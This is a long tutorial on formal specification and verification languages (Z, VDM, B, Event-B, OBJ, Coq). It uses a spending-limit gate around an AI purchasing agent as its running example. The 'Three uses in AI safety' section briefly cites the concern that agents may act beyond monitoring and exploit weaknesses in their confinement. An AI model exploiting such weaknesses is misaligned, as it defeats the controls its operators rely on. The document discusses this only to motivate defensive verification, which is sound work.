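# Formal specification and verification languages (Z, VDM, OBJ, Coq) as tools for AI safety

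## What is a formal specification, and what does proving a program against one mean?

A formal specification is a statement, in a language with a mathematically defined meaning, of what a computer system must do. Formal verification means proving, by mathematical argument rather than by trial, that a particular system does it. *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) traces the idea to three papers, by Alan Turing in 1949, Robert Floyd in 1967 and C. A. R. Hoare in 1969. For most of the time since, engineers reserved it for a few critical programs because the proofs took years of expert labour. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took roughly twenty person-years. AI systems can now write many such proofs, which has reduced the labour required and revived discussion of the subject.

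A specification is formal if it is written in a formal specification language. Wing's 1990 survey, *A Specifier's Introduction to Formal Methods*, defines such a language by three parts: a notation, a universe of objects that sentences in the notation can describe, and a precise rule for which objects satisfy which sentences. When the objects are programs, a program that satisfies a specification is an implementation of it, and a program is correct only in relation to a specification it satisfies. English does not meet Wing's definition because an English sentence can have several meanings, while a formal sentence has exactly one, though it may not be the one its writer intended. A careless specification can also contradict itself, in which case no program satisfies it.

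### The vocabulary on a small example

Suppose a company lets an AI agent buy things on its behalf and puts a small program, the payment gate, between the agent and the bank account. The gate stores the total paid so far, called spent, and a limit, both in whole cents. The agent can request one operation, pay(a), where a is an amount of zero or more. If spent + a is within the limit, the payment succeeds and the gate adds a to spent. Otherwise, the gate rejects the payment and changes nothing. This description of the gate is an informal specification, and any code that behaves this way, in any language, is an implementation.

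A precondition is what must hold before an operation runs, and a postcondition is what the operation then guarantees. For a successful payment, the precondition is spent + a ≤ limit, and the postcondition is that the new total equals the old total plus a. In Wing's account, the caller is responsible for the precondition and the implementer for the postcondition, and if the caller breaks the precondition, the operation may do anything. This is unsuitable for a program meant to confine an agent, because the agent is the caller, and a program that paid every request above the limit would still meet the specification. The specification must therefore also require the program to refuse those requests, so that pay(a) has a defined result whatever the agent requests.

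An invariant is a property that holds at the start and that every operation preserves. The gate's invariant is spent ≤ limit. At the start, the total is zero. If a payment succeeds, the new total is spent + a, which the gate has already checked is within the limit. If the gate refuses the payment, the total doesn't change. Each call therefore preserves the invariant, and so does any sequence of calls.

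The same reasoning deals with loops. *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) proves the correctness of a program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction. The program starts with a remainder r = x and a quotient q = 0, and as long as y ≤ r it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The invariant is x = r + y × q, which holds at the start and after every pass, because r decreases by y and y × q increases by y. When the loop stops, r is also smaller than y, so q is the quotient and r is the remainder. Hoare also pointed out that a theorem of this kind concerns only runs that finish, so it is still true when y = 0, even though the loop then never stops.

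Refinement is a step from an abstract specification to a more concrete one that preserves every property the first guarantees. A programmer might prefer to store only the amount remaining, which is limit − spent, and to approve a payment when a ≤ remaining. To justify the change, somebody has to prove that the new test passes exactly when the old one did, and that subtracting a from remaining matches adding a to spent. Such formulas are called proof obligations, and the program does not count as verified until somebody has proved them all. Even a short program can produce several. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (Lahiri, 2026) works through a two-line Python function that adds 1 to every number in a list and returns the average. The precondition is that the list is not empty, and the postcondition is that the result equals the ordinary average plus 1. Translating the function and these conditions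 into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, gives seven obligations.

### System, environment, property

Results in this field have the form "system S, in environment E, satisfies property P." The proof uses an environment model, which is a formal description of the hardware, operating system, users and physical surroundings. The specifier can constrain the system but can only make assumptions about its environment. Wing writes the relation between the two as an implication, Environment ⇒ System, which means that the system behaves as specified if the environment behaves as assumed. If the environment behaves differently, the proof gives no guarantee about the system's behavior.

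For seL4, S is the kernel's C code and P is its agreement with an abstract specification. For E, the team's paper *seL4* lists a compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code that they assumed to be correct. In OSS-Verify, a more recent project by Anthropic and the company Theorem, an AI agent writes proofs about open-source libraries. As Lim and colleagues describe it, S is one compiled program, made up of a library and a short test routine that calls it. E is two formal models, one of the RISC-V processor and one of a single-threaded Linux process. P is that the program ends normally, with no memory errors or failed assertions, on every input smaller than 64 MB.

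For the payment gate, P is the invariant, and most of the difficulty is in E. One assumption in E is that requests arrive one at a time. If the limit is 100 and 60 is already spent, two simultaneous requests for 40 can both be checked against the total of 60 and approved, which brings the payments to 140. Another assumption is that the machine's arithmetic matches ordinary whole-number arithmetic. Hoare noted that computers treat a sum too large to store in several ways, one of which is to wrap round past zero. On a machine that can store only the numbers 0 to 255, with a limit of 200 and 150 spent, a request for 120 gives 270, which wraps round to 14. The gate approves the payment and records a total of 14, although 270 has left the account. The proof above is still correct for whole numbers, but it does not apply to this machine, whose arithmetic differs once a sum exceeds 255.

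### What a proof adds to testing

*Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) argues against relying on tests, using the example of a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Each multiplication took tens of microseconds, so trying all 2^54 possible pairs of inputs would have taken more than 10,000 years. Any feasible test covers a negligible share of these pairs, yet users expect every result to be right, because nobody knows in advance which ones they will need. Dijkstra concluded, in an often-quoted remark, that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs "but never to show their ...".

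Taken literally, the remark is too strong. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* observes that for a function with finitely many inputs, testing all of them does amount to a proof. But even a finite number of inputs can quickly become too large to test. If the payment gate stores its total, its limit and the requested amount as 64-bit numbers, there are 2^192 combinations. The three-sentence argument for the invariant covers every combination in which spent + a still fits into 64 bits. It could be that short because it used the gate's text and not only its observed behaviour, as Dijkstra said proofs must.

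Checking every input can reveal bugs that random testing is unlikely to find. Lim and colleagues report that OSS-Verify found hundreds of bugs, including some that occur only with inputs of tens of megabytes. The strongest property people commonly prove is functional correctness, which means that a program's results match its specification for every permitted input. The seL4 project points out that this also rules out whole classes of ordinary programming errors, such as buffer overflows, without a separate proof for each.

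### What remains to be trusted

The trusted base of a proof is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it seems to mean, but that the proof itself does not check. *ZKP Security Tools and Verification* (2026), a survey of verification for a branch of cryptography, traces it to two sources: what people chose to model, and the tools that did the proving. The proofs in OSS-Verify, typically about 600,000 lines each, are in Coq, a proof assistant, which is a program in which people or AI systems write proofs that a machine checks. (Its developers renamed it Rocq in 2025, but much of the literature uses the older name.) Lim and colleagues write that hardly anyone needs to read those lines, provided that all three parts of OSS-Verify's trusted base are right: the statement proved is the intended one, the environment model matches real machines, and the checker is sound, meaning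 that it accepts no proof of a false statement.

Even a correct proof can mislead people if the statement it proves is narrower than they assume. Lim and colleagues built a small library with functions to open, read and close a data stream, along with a test routine that opens a stream, reads once and closes it. One can prove that this routine never crashes on any input up to 64 MB. But a program that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream, which the library's rules allow, runs 16 bytes past the end of the data. The theorem is true, but it covers only the test routine and does not show that the library is safe for other programs to use.

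seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* gives the fullest plain-language account of assumptions about the environment. The seL4 team assumes that about 340 lines of ARM assembly code and about 1,200 lines of kernel startup code are correct, and that no attached device overwrites the kernel's memory. It makes no claim about secrets that leak through timing. The team does not see this list as a defect, because it replaces many thousands of lines that somebody would have to trust with a few short, specific items. That is fair as long as somebody checks those items. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), which describes the verification of another kernel, xv6, with the help of AI agents, acknowledges the limits of such checking. That team ran conformance tests on its model of the machine and its devices, but tests don't cover all possible cases as a proof would. During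 the work, it also found and fixed a bug in the published RISC-V model it relied on.

The checker is probably the least of these worries. In a modern proof assistant, a small kernel checks the proofs, and seL4's developers advise anyone who doubts their proof to look first at its assumptions about hardware and code. Writing about safety-critical systems in *Formal Methods* in the early 1990s, Barroca and McDermid were more worried about tools, which were often more complex than the programs being checked. But they also held that most significant software errors begin in the specification.

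### Methods and families

Verification in the strict sense used so far means deductive proof, in which a person, an AI system or an automatic solver builds an argument from the program's text and a machine checks it. A failed attempt leaves open whether the program meets its specification, since, as Lahiri notes, the search for a proof may just have been poor. In model checking, the user builds a finite model of the system, and the tool examines every state the model can reach. If a state breaks the property, the tool usually returns a concrete sequence of steps that leads to it. Some tools, such as CBMC for C programs, follow loops only to a fixed depth, so they are good at finding bugs, but a clean result holds only up to that depth. Run-time checking monitors the system as it operates and raises an alarm or intervenes when the system is about to break a rule. It requires no proof about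 the system it monitors, but it covers only the runs that actually happen. The payment gate is a run-time check on the agent. The proof is about the gate, and the limit holds without any proof about the agent.

The languages for writing specifications fall into families.

| Family | Examples | What people write down | What the tools do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based specification | Z, VDM | A state, and the operations that change it | Check syntax and types, produce proof obligations, help to prove them |
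| Algebraic specification | OBJ and its successors | Operations, and equations that relate them | Run the equations as rules for rewriting one expression into another |
| Proof assistants | Coq, Lean, Isabelle | Definitions, programs, theorems and proofs | Check every step of every proof |

The first two rows follow Barroca and McDermid, who add further classes for systems in which many things happen at once and warn that the boundaries between classes are unclear in practice. A model-based description of the payment gate would start from the two stored numbers. An algebraic one would consist only of equations, such as "the total after a successful payment of a equals the total before it plus a", with no stored numbers. People can write both kinds of specification in a proof assistant, so proof assistants are not an alternative to either style.

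### Three uses in AI safety

People who recommend these methods for AI safety may have quite different projects in mind, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

One project is to verify the ordinary software that runs and confines AI systems, such as operating-system kernels, access controls and payment gates. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, supports this, arguing that agents may act in ways people cannot fully monitor and may try to exploit weaknesses in the systems they run on. It concedes that verification cannot remove all risk, but holds that securing even the parts people can define formally would leave an agent fewer weaknesses to exploit. Here S is conventional code, which the field has decades of practice with.

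Another approach is to prove that code written by AI systems meets its specification. Lahiri observes that coding agents have increased the need for assurance, because developers now ship so much code they did not write, and that the agents are also unexpectedly good at producing proofs. S is again conventional code, but an AI system writes it and may also write the specification and the proof. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on the security of agentic systems, therefore argues that an AI system may help produce formal evidence, but that others must be able to inspect that evidence independently.

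The most ambitious project is to prove how an AI system itself behaves. For the company with the payment gate, this would mean proving that the agent only ever requests payments its employer would approve. S would then be a neural network, a very large array of numbers produced by training and not written with a proof in mind, and there is no accepted formula for "would approve" to use as P. The theorem about the gate doesn't require analyzing the network or defining approval. It holds whatever the agent requests, but it doesn't show whether the payments under the limit were good ones.

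## How do Z and VDM describe a system through its states?

Z and VDM, the best-known model-based languages, both describe a system through its state, the values it stores at a given moment. They share most of their mathematics but differ in what the writer must state explicitly and what follows by calculation. This difference affects how mistakes in a specification are found. The payment gate is small enough to write out in both languages.

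### The gate in Z

Z consists of ordinary logic and set theory in which every expression has a type. The basic type is ℤ, the integers. A writer can add a type by listing its values:

```
Reply ::= paid | refused
```

Types in Z prevent the paradoxes of early set theory, such as the set of all sets that do not contain themselves. A set never has the same type as its members, so x ∈ x ("x is a member of x") is not legal Z. A type checker can also catch simple mistakes, such as comparing a reply with an amount of money. But it accepts a total of −5 cents, because ℕ, the whole numbers from zero up, is a subset of the integers ℤ and not a type of its own. Only a proof can show that such a total never arises.

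The unit of a Z specification is the schema, a named box with declarations above the line and conditions below it.

```
┌─ Gate ───────────────
│ spent : ℕ
│ limit : ℕ
├──────────────────────
│ spent ≤ limit
└──────────────────────
```

The colon means "is a member of", and the condition is the gate's invariant. A schema stands for the set of all values that satisfy its conditions. Gate therefore includes a state with a total of 60 and a limit of 100, but not one with a total of 120 and the same limit.

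An operation is also a schema, which relates the state before the operation to the state after it. Plain names stand for values before the operation, and names with a prime (′) stand for values after it. Gate′ is the Gate schema with a prime on every name, so it includes the condition spent′ ≤ limit′. ΔGate (delta, for change) joins Gate and Gate′. ΞGate (xi) also joins them, but adds the conditions spent′ = spent and limit′ = limit, so nothing changes. Input names end in a question mark, and output names end in an exclamation mark.

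```
┌─ GateInit ───────────
│ Gate′
├──────────────────────
│ spent′ = 0
└──────────────────────

┌─ PayOK ──────────────
│ ΔGate
│ a? : ℕ
│ r! : Reply
├──────────────────────
│ spent′ = spent + a?
│ limit′ = limit
│ r! = paid
└──────────────────────

┌─ PayRefused ─────────
│ ΞGate
│ a? : ℕ
│ r! : Reply
├──────────────────────
│ spent + a? > limit
│ r! = refused
└──────────────────────

Pay ≙ PayOK ∨ PayRefused
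```

GateInit refers only to the state after initialization, because there is no state before it. The company can choose any limit. Somebody should still prove that at least one initial state exists, and a total of 0 with a limit of 100 is enough to show this. In the last line, ≙ introduces a definition and ∨ means "or", so each call to Pay satisfies PayOK or PayRefused.

### Calculating the precondition

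PayOK contains no test of the request against the limit, and it does not need one. In Z, the precondition of an operation is a formula that the reader calculates: it is true of exactly those states and inputs for which some permitted outcome exists. The symbol for "there exists" is ∃, the dot means "such that", and ∧ means "and". Written out in full, the precondition of PayOK is:

```
∃ spent′, limit′ : ℕ; r! : Reply •
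    spent ≤ limit  ∧  spent′ ≤ limit′  ∧
    spent′ = spent + a?  ∧  limit′ = limit  ∧  r! = paid
```

If a formula claims that some x exists and also fixes x as equal to an expression e, one can drop the claim and write e wherever x stood, provided that e belongs to the right set. Here the equations fix all three unknowns. Substituting them leaves:

```
spent ≤ limit  ∧  spent + a? ≤ limit
```

Since a? is never negative, the right-hand condition implies the left-hand one, and the precondition simplifies to spent + a? ≤ limit. This test follows from the invariant, because Gate′ allows no state in which the total exceeds the limit.

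This is concise, but a writer who wrongly believes that PayOK covers every request gets no warning. An operation in Z may do anything when its precondition is false, so writers usually calculate the precondition and compare it with the one they expected. The same calculation for PayRefused gives spent + a? > limit. When "or" joins two operations, the combined operation's precondition holds whenever either of theirs does. Pay therefore has a defined result in every state and for every amount, which a program that confines an agent needs.

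The obligation that Pay preserves the invariant is, in this form, true by definition, because both halves of Pay include Gate′. To get a theorem with some content, one has to leave out Gate′ and keep only the equations, which is closer to what a program does. There are then two formulas to prove, one for a paid request and one for a refusal:

```
spent ≤ limit ∧ spent + a? ≤ limit ∧
spent′ = spent + a? ∧ limit′ = limit   ⇒   spent′ ≤ limit′

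spent ≤ limit ∧ spent + a? > limit ∧
spent′ = spent ∧ limit′ = limit        ⇒   spent′ ≤ limit′
```

For a paid request, substituting the equations turns the conclusion into spent + a? ≤ limit, which is one of the assumptions. For a refusal, the conclusion becomes spent ≤ limit, which held before the call. If a programmer left out the test, the upper formula would lack the assumption spent + a? ≤ limit and would be false for a request of 50 when the limit is 100 and 60 is already spent.

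The specification can't enforce the spending limit without the line limit′ = limit in PayOK. If that line is removed, limit′ can be any number at least as large as spent + a?, so the precondition is true for every request. A program that raised its own limit whenever a payment would exceed it would then satisfy the specification and preserve the invariant.

### Combining schemas

Large Z specifications are built from small schemas joined by the operators of the schema calculus. Joining two schemas with ∧ requires the conditions of both to hold. If the company also wanted to count requests, a writer could describe the counter in a separate schema, Count, and define the combined operation as Pay ∧ Count, without changing Pay.

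Z can also combine schemas in sequence. Pay ⨾ Pay describes two calls in a row, with the state after the first serving as the state before the second. Z treats inputs or outputs with the same name as one value, so Pay ⨾ Pay covers only two requests for the same amount that get the same reply. With 60 of 100 spent and two requests for 40, the gate should pay one and refuse the other, but r! cannot be both paid and refused, so the combined operation has no permitted outcome. The writer has to rename the input and output of one call, as in Pay ⨾ Pay[b?/a?, s!/r!].

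### The same gate in VDM

The letters stand for Vienna Development Method. In the keyboard-friendly notation of its specification language, VDM-SL, the gate looks like this:

```
types
  Reply = <Paid> | <Refused>

state Gate of
  spent : nat
  limit : nat
inv  mk_Gate(s, l) == s <= l
init g == g = mk_Gate(0, 100)
end

operations
PAY_OK (a : nat)
ext  wr spent : nat
     rd limit : nat
pre  spent + a <= limit
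post spent = spent~ + a;

PAY (a : nat) r : Reply
ext  wr spent : nat
     rd limit : nat
pre  true
post if spent~ + a <= limit
     then spent = spent~ + a and r = <Paid>
     else spent = spent~ and r = <Refused>
```

The type nat is the same set as ℕ, mk_Gate(s, l) is the state with total s and limit l, and inv introduces the invariant. The ext clause lists the variables an operation may access, with wr permitting reading and writing and rd permitting only reading. Since PAY can only read the limit, the writer need not state that it stays the same, and the self-raising limit cannot occur. In a postcondition, a plain name stands for the value after the operation and a tilde marks the value before it, which is the reverse of Z's convention.

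PAY_OK has an explicit precondition, which the writer could have got wrong, so VDM adds a proof obligation called satisfiability. In his textbook *Systematic Software Development Using VDM*, Cliff Jones states that for every argument that meets a function's precondition, some result must meet the postcondition. He adds that the danger of error is greater with operations. An operation's obligation also covers the state, so for every valid state in which the precondition holds, there must be a valid state afterwards that meets the postcondition.

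PAY_OK passes because the new total can only be spent~ + a, which the precondition keeps within the limit. Without the precondition, the operation would have to work for every amount. With 60 of 100 spent and a request for 50, the postcondition would require a total of 110, which the invariant forbids, so no valid new state would exist and the obligation would be false. In Z, the same omission only narrows the calculated precondition. In VDM, it leaves a formula that nobody can prove, which is an advantage only if somebody tries to prove it.

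### Terms without a value

Specifications often contain expressions that sometimes have no value. Suppose an auditor wants the average payment to stay at or below 50, and writes "n = 0 or spent / n ≤ 50", where n is the number of payments and spent is their total. Before the first payment, n is 0 and the division has no result. Classical logic has only the values true and false, so we must add something to it to give this formula a definite meaning.

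VDM uses a logic of partial functions, which are functions that give no result for some arguments. Jones's table for "or" is as follows:

| or | true | no value | false |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| no value | true | no value | no value |
| false | true | no value | false |

Jones suggests picturing a program that evaluates both sides in parallel and stops as soon as one of them determines the answer. The auditor's sentence is true when n = 0 because its left side is true, and it would still be true with the sides swapped. The swapped sentence would not be true in many programming languages, because they evaluate from left to right and would reach the division first.

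The point matters most for implications, which are the usual form of a proof obligation. One of Jones's examples is a function subp that subtracts by counting: subp(i, j) is 0 if i = j, and otherwise subp(i, j + 1) + 1. Thus subp(5, 3) is 2, but subp(3, 5) counts upwards for ever. The obligation is i ≥ j ⇒ subp(i, j) = i − j. For 3 and 5, the left side is false and the right side has no value. Since "A implies B" is short for "not A, or B", the table makes the implication true. This is the desired result, because the obligation covers only cases where i ≥ j.

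In VDM's logic, "E or not E" is no longer a law, since it has no value when E has none. Jones considers this a virtue, because there is no reason to expect "5/0 = 1 or 5/0 ≠ 1" to be true. He concedes that it makes some proofs longer, because even when E₂ follows from E₁, one must also show that E₁ has a value before concluding E₁ ⇒ E₂. Z keeps classical logic, so "E or not E" remains a law. A statement about 5/0 is either true or false in Z, but the rules do not determine which.

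Other differences matter more in everyday work. VDM-SL has an executable subset, so people can run a specification written in that subset on examples before building the system, while Z is generally not executable. VDM also came with rules for developing a specification into a program. *ZRC – A Refinement Calculus for Z* calls the lack of such rules for Z "a widely recognised problem" and proposes a set of them.

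### A refinement: from a total to a list

Suppose the company's accountants want to see each payment, so the programmer decides to store a list of payments in place of the total. In VDM, the new state has a list called log and the same limit. Its invariant is sum(log) <= limit, where sum adds up a list: sum([]) is 0 for the empty list, and otherwise the sum is the first item plus the sum of the rest. The new operation has this postcondition, in which ^ joins two lists:

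```
if sum(log~) + a <= limit
then log = log~ ^ [a] and r = <Paid>
else log = log~ and r = <Refused>
```

To compare the two designs, the programmer supplies a retrieve function, which recovers the abstract state from the concrete one. Here it is retr(log, limit) = (sum(log), limit). Different lists can give the same total, for example [60], [20, 40] and [40, 20]. The new invariant ensures that the retrieved state is always a valid state of the original gate. These obligations remain:

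| Obligation | What somebody must prove | For the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Some concrete state represents each valid abstract state | The one-item list [spent] has the right sum |
| Initial state | The concrete starting state represents the abstract one | sum([]) = 0 |
| Domain rule | Wherever the abstract precondition holds, the concrete one holds too | Both operations accept every request |
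| Modelling rule | Seen through retr, every concrete step meets the abstract postcondition | Adding a to the list must add a to the sum |

The modelling rule takes the most work to prove. A refusal changes neither the list nor its sum. For a payment, the programmer needs to show that sum(p ^ [a]) = sum(p) + a for every list p, which follows by induction on the length of p. If p is empty, both sides equal a. If p has first item x and remainder t, then sum(p ^ [a]) is x + sum(t ^ [a]). By the assumption for the shorter list t, this equals x + sum(t) + a, which is sum(p) + a.

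Suppose, for example, that the program mistakenly adds refused requests to the list too. With 60 of 100 spent, a refused request for 50 leaves the list [60, 50]. The retrieve function then gives 110, but the abstract postcondition requires 60, so the proof fails.

If the original specification instead stored the list of payments and the program stored only the total, no retrieve function would exist, because the separate payments cannot be recovered from their sum. Yet if no operation reveals the list, the two systems behave identically to every user. Such a specification has implementation bias, meaning that its state contains detail its operations do not need. The specifier can fix this by choosing the least detailed state that supports the operations, or by linking the two states with a more general relation, as refinement in Z usually does.

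Even a complete proof here doesn't show that the program is fast enough or protects privacy, because the original specification made no guarantees about either. Jones limits his subject to what a system does and sets aside its performance and cost. The list grows with every payment, so a program that adds up the whole list on each request will get slower. The list also stores details that the total did not, which could matter for privacy.

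### From Vienna and Oxford to Event-B

Z and VDM come from a small circle of people. In the 1960s, IBM's laboratory in Vienna set out to define the huge programming language PL/I mathematically. *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK* (Jones and Thomas, 2020) recounts that the group returned to PL/I in the early 1970s to build a compiler for a new kind of machine. IBM never built the machine, but the group preserved its method for describing languages by publishing it. Jones, who had worked in Vienna and at IBM's English laboratory in Hursley, developed the part of VDM that deals with programs in general, and wrote the first book on it in 1980.

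Jean-Raymond Abrial, who originated Z, came to formal specification from databases. *Beyond Objects* (2026) traces his ideas to a 1974 paper in which the state of a system is a collection of relations between objects. He arrived at Oxford in 1979, at the same time as Jones, and Hoare put them in the same office. According to Jones and Thomas, Jones wrote specifications in VDM there while Abrial experimented with what became Z. Z's schema calculus took shape around 1983, during a project to specify IBM's transaction software. IBM's engineers pressed for a Z standard, but ISO, the international standards body, didn't approve one until 2002, nine years after the project ended and six years after VDM-SL got its standard in 1996.

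Abrial had by then moved on. Back in France he designed the B-method, which covers the whole route from specification to code and which engineers used for the software of a Paris metro line. In B, the writer describes a change of state as a substitution, much like an assignment in a program: spent := spent + a. To check the invariant, a tool puts spent + a in place of spent and produces the obligation

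```
spent ≤ limit ∧ spent + a ≤ limit  ⇒  spent + a ≤ limit
```

This is the Z version's formula for a paid request, with the after-values substituted. In VDM, a tool generates a routine obligation for every operation to prove what was true by definition in Z.

In Event-B, Abrial's next design, events replace the operations that a caller invokes. Each event has a guard, a condition that must hold for the event to occur. Unlike a precondition, which the caller must satisfy, a guard restricts the system itself, and the eventual code has to enforce it. One model can contain events of both the program and its surroundings, so it can include what the agent and the bank do.

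The simple proof about the gate failed for two overlapping requests, so they are a good test of this method. Suppose one event, Check, approves an amount a if spent + a ≤ limit, and a later event, Debit, adds an approved amount to spent. For Debit to preserve the invariant, spent + a ≤ limit must follow from the fact that Check approved a earlier. It doesn't, because with 60 of 100 spent, Check can approve both 40 and 30, and the two debits bring the total to 130. The failed proof suggests storing the sum of approved but unpaid amounts as reserved and strengthening the invariant to spent + reserved ≤ limit. Check now requires spent + reserved + a ≤ limit and adds a to reserved. Debit requires a ≤ reserved and moves a from reserved to spent, which leaves their sum unchanged. Both events preserve the new invariant, which implies the old one.

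*Beyond Objects* applies Abrial's relational states and events to the division of ordinary software into modules. According to the paper, writers on formal methods have mostly considered this subject only where it affects the difficulty of a proof.

### Tools

For a long time, people wrote Z and VDM specifications largely by hand. Jones and Thomas report that Praxis, a British software company that used both languages to specify whole systems, found almost no tools for them, which limited its ability to build prototypes, carry out proofs or generate code. The computer scientist Jim Horning distinguished "mental versus metal tools", and some feared that software would distract people from the thinking that a good abstract model requires. Jones and Thomas partly agree, but they call it short-sighted not to check at least the syntax and types of any large block of formulas, particularly since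 revisions introduce more inconsistencies than first drafts.

VDM users now have Overture, a free, open-source set of tools that has moved from Eclipse to Visual Studio Code. An older VDM checker, SpecBox, is still available, but its makers no longer maintain it. For Z, Mike Spivey wrote the first type checker, and the Community Z Tools project offers others. ProofPower supports machine-checked proofs about Z specifications. Lemma 1's *Proof in Z with ProofPower* is a set of course slides, copyright 1992 to 2011, for people who already have a working knowledge of Z and the tool. The B family had tools from early on. Abrial developed Atelier B for the B-method, and the French companies ClearSy and Systerel later took over its support. A European research project built Rodin, the main tool for Event-B, and four industrial companies tried it out in a follow-up project.

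## How do OBJ and algebraic specification describe a system through equations?

An algebraic specification names some operations and gives equations that relate their results, without the state variables that Z and VDM start from. OBJ, a family of languages that Joseph Goguen and his colleagues began in the 1970s, can also run such a specification by treating each equation as an instruction to replace its left side with its right side.

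### The gate as equations

A specification starts with a signature, which lists the sorts (the kinds of value) and the operations, along with the sorts that each operation takes and returns. The payment gate needs one new sort, State, and the whole numbers, which OBJ supplies in a module called NAT. With a limit of 250, the specification is:

```
obj GATE is
  protecting NAT .
  sort State .
  op init  : -> State .
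  op pay   : Nat State -> State .
  op spent : State -> Nat .
  var A : Nat .
  var S : State .
  eq spent(init) = 0 .
  cq spent(pay(A, S)) = spent(S) + A  if spent(S) + A <= 250 .
  cq spent(pay(A, S)) = spent(S)      if spent(S) + A > 250 .
endo
```

Here init is the starting state, pay takes an amount and a state and returns the state after the request, and spent returns the total. The keyword cq introduces an equation that holds only under a condition. An expression made from the operations is a term. The term for a state records the requests that led to it, with the latest on the outside, so pay(20, pay(240, init)) is the state after a request for 240 and then one for 20. Its total works out as follows:

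```
spent(pay(20, pay(240, init)))
  → spent(pay(240, init))     refusal, because 240 + 20 > 250
  → spent(init) + 240         payment, because 0 + 240 <= 250
  → 0 + 240                   equation for init
  → 240                       arithmetic
```

To test the condition in the top step, OBJ has to calculate the inner total of 240 separately, by the same method.

### No junk and no confusion

Equations alone do not determine which values exist. An algebra for a signature supplies a set of values for each sort and a function for each operation, and quite different algebras can satisfy the same equations. Take addition on numbers built from 0 and an operation s that adds 1, so that s s 0 is 2:

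```
eq 0 + N = N .
eq (s M) + N = s (M + N) .
```

The whole numbers satisfy both equations, and so does the arithmetic of a machine that stores only 0 to 255 and wraps back to 0 after 255. Strings of letters satisfy them too, if 0 stands for the empty string, s puts an "a" in front of a string, and + joins two strings.

The usual way to single out the intended algebra is to impose two conditions, which Meseguer and Goguen, in *Initiality, induction, and computability*, call "no junk" and "no confusion". No junk means that the operations can build every value. The string "b" is junk because adding "a" to the empty string never produces it. No confusion means that two values are equal only if the equations prove it. The 8-bit machine breaks this condition because it treats 256 and 0 as the same number, though the equations don't prove them equal. Goguen (2021), in *Theorem Proving and Algebra*,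 compares the conditions to the rules of a fair mystery story: the culprit must be a character the author has introduced, and two characters are different people unless the author has indicated otherwise.

An algebra that meets both conditions is an initial algebra. Formally, exactly one structure-preserving map leads from it to each algebra that satisfies the equations. One way to construct it is to take all the terms without variables and group those that the equations prove equal. Goguen shows that every set of equations has an initial algebra, and that any two initial algebras for the same equations differ only in how they represent their values. The writer therefore need not decide whether the gate stores its total in binary or decimal.

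### Running the equations

OBJ's reduce command searches a term for a part that matches the left side of an equation, replaces that part with the right side, and repeats this until nothing matches. The result is a normal form. Each step replaces equals with equals, so a normal form equals the original term. However, a term may have no normal form, or more than one.

A set of rules terminates if no term allows an endless series of steps. The commutative law of addition is true for whole numbers, but as a rule it never stops:

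```
eq M + N = N + M .
0 + s 0  →  s 0 + 0  →  0 + s 0  →  ...
```

OBJ avoids this by letting the writer declare in the signature that + is commutative. Matching then ignores the order of the two numbers, so no separate rule for commutativity is needed.

A set of rules is confluent if, whenever a term can rewrite to two different terms, further steps can bring them back together. Suppose someone leaves out the conditions in the gate's specification:

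```
eq spent(pay(A, S)) = spent(S) + A .
eq spent(pay(A, S)) = spent(S) .
```

Now spent(pay(20, init)) can reduce to 20 or to 0, depending on which rule the tool tries first. As equations, the two lines also imply that 20 = 0, and that every other amount equals 0 too. A contradictory specification in Z has no implementation, but these equations still have an initial algebra, in which all numbers are equal. In that algebra "300 <= 250" has the same value as "0 <= 250", so a proof that the gate respects its limit would be worthless.

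One can check confluence by examining the terms that can be rewritten in two ways in a single step. This is not always enough, as an example from Goguen's book shows. Its rules are a → b, a → c, b → a and b → d. If a rewrites to either b or c, the two results can still meet at c, because b can return to a. Likewise, the two results of rewriting b can meet at d. But a has two normal forms, c and d, so the rules are not confluent. The single-step check misses this because the rules can loop endlessly between a and b. Newman's lemma, proved in 1942, shows that checking single steps is sufficient for rules that terminate.

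If a set of rules is terminating and confluent, every term has exactly one normal form. A computer can then decide whether the equations prove two terms equal by reducing both and comparing their normal forms. OBJ's == operator does this.

### Proving the limit by induction

Reduction cannot prove that spent(S) ≤ 250 for every state S, because no equation applies to spent(S) unless we know which operation produced S. The proof uses induction on the constructors, which are the operations that build states (here, init and pay).

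For init, the total is 0. For pay(A, S), we assume that spent(S) ≤ 250 and check each of the two conditional equations. As in the earlier argument, neither a payment nor a refusal breaks the invariant, so every state built from init and pay satisfies it.

This covers all states only if there is no junk. Suppose we add a state called corrupt, with a total of 300, that stays the same after every request. All three of the gate's equations still hold, since 300 + A is always above 250 and the gate refuses every request, but the invariant is false for corrupt. Proving the invariant therefore requires the no-junk condition as well as the equations. Meseguer and Goguen show that this condition is equivalent to the principle of induction over the operations. For a real gate, it amounts to assuming that nothing in the environment changes the stored total except through init and pay. An administrator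 who edits the database by hand could create the corrupt state.

OBJ users write such proofs as proof scores, which are short files of declarations and reductions. If every reduction gives the expected result, the theorem holds. This is the case of a successful payment:

```
open GATE .
  op st  : -> State .
  op amt : -> Nat .
  eq (spent(st) <= 250) = true .
  eq (spent(st) + amt <= 250) = true .
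  red spent(pay(amt, st)) <= 250 .
close
```

The new constants st and amt stand for an arbitrary state and amount. The upper equation is the induction assumption, the lower one defines the case, and the reduction gives true. The user must write similar passages for init and for a refusal. *Proof Scores* (Riesco, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) reports that no tool warns a user who forgets a case in a plain proof score, and that this is one reason the method has not spread further. It also describes a newer tool, the CafeInMaude Proof Generator, that tries to turn a proof score into a complete formal proof and lists the parts for which it fails.

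### Too few equations and too many

John Guttag's 1975 dissertation introduced two tests for a set of equations, sufficient completeness and consistency. A specification is sufficiently complete if every term that should denote ordinary data, such as a number, equals an ordinary value. Without the refusal equation, the gate's specification fails this test because the term spent(pay(20, pay(240, init))) has sort Nat, but the equations do not make it equal to 0, 1, 2 or any other ordinary number. The initial algebra contains it as an extra element of sort Nat.

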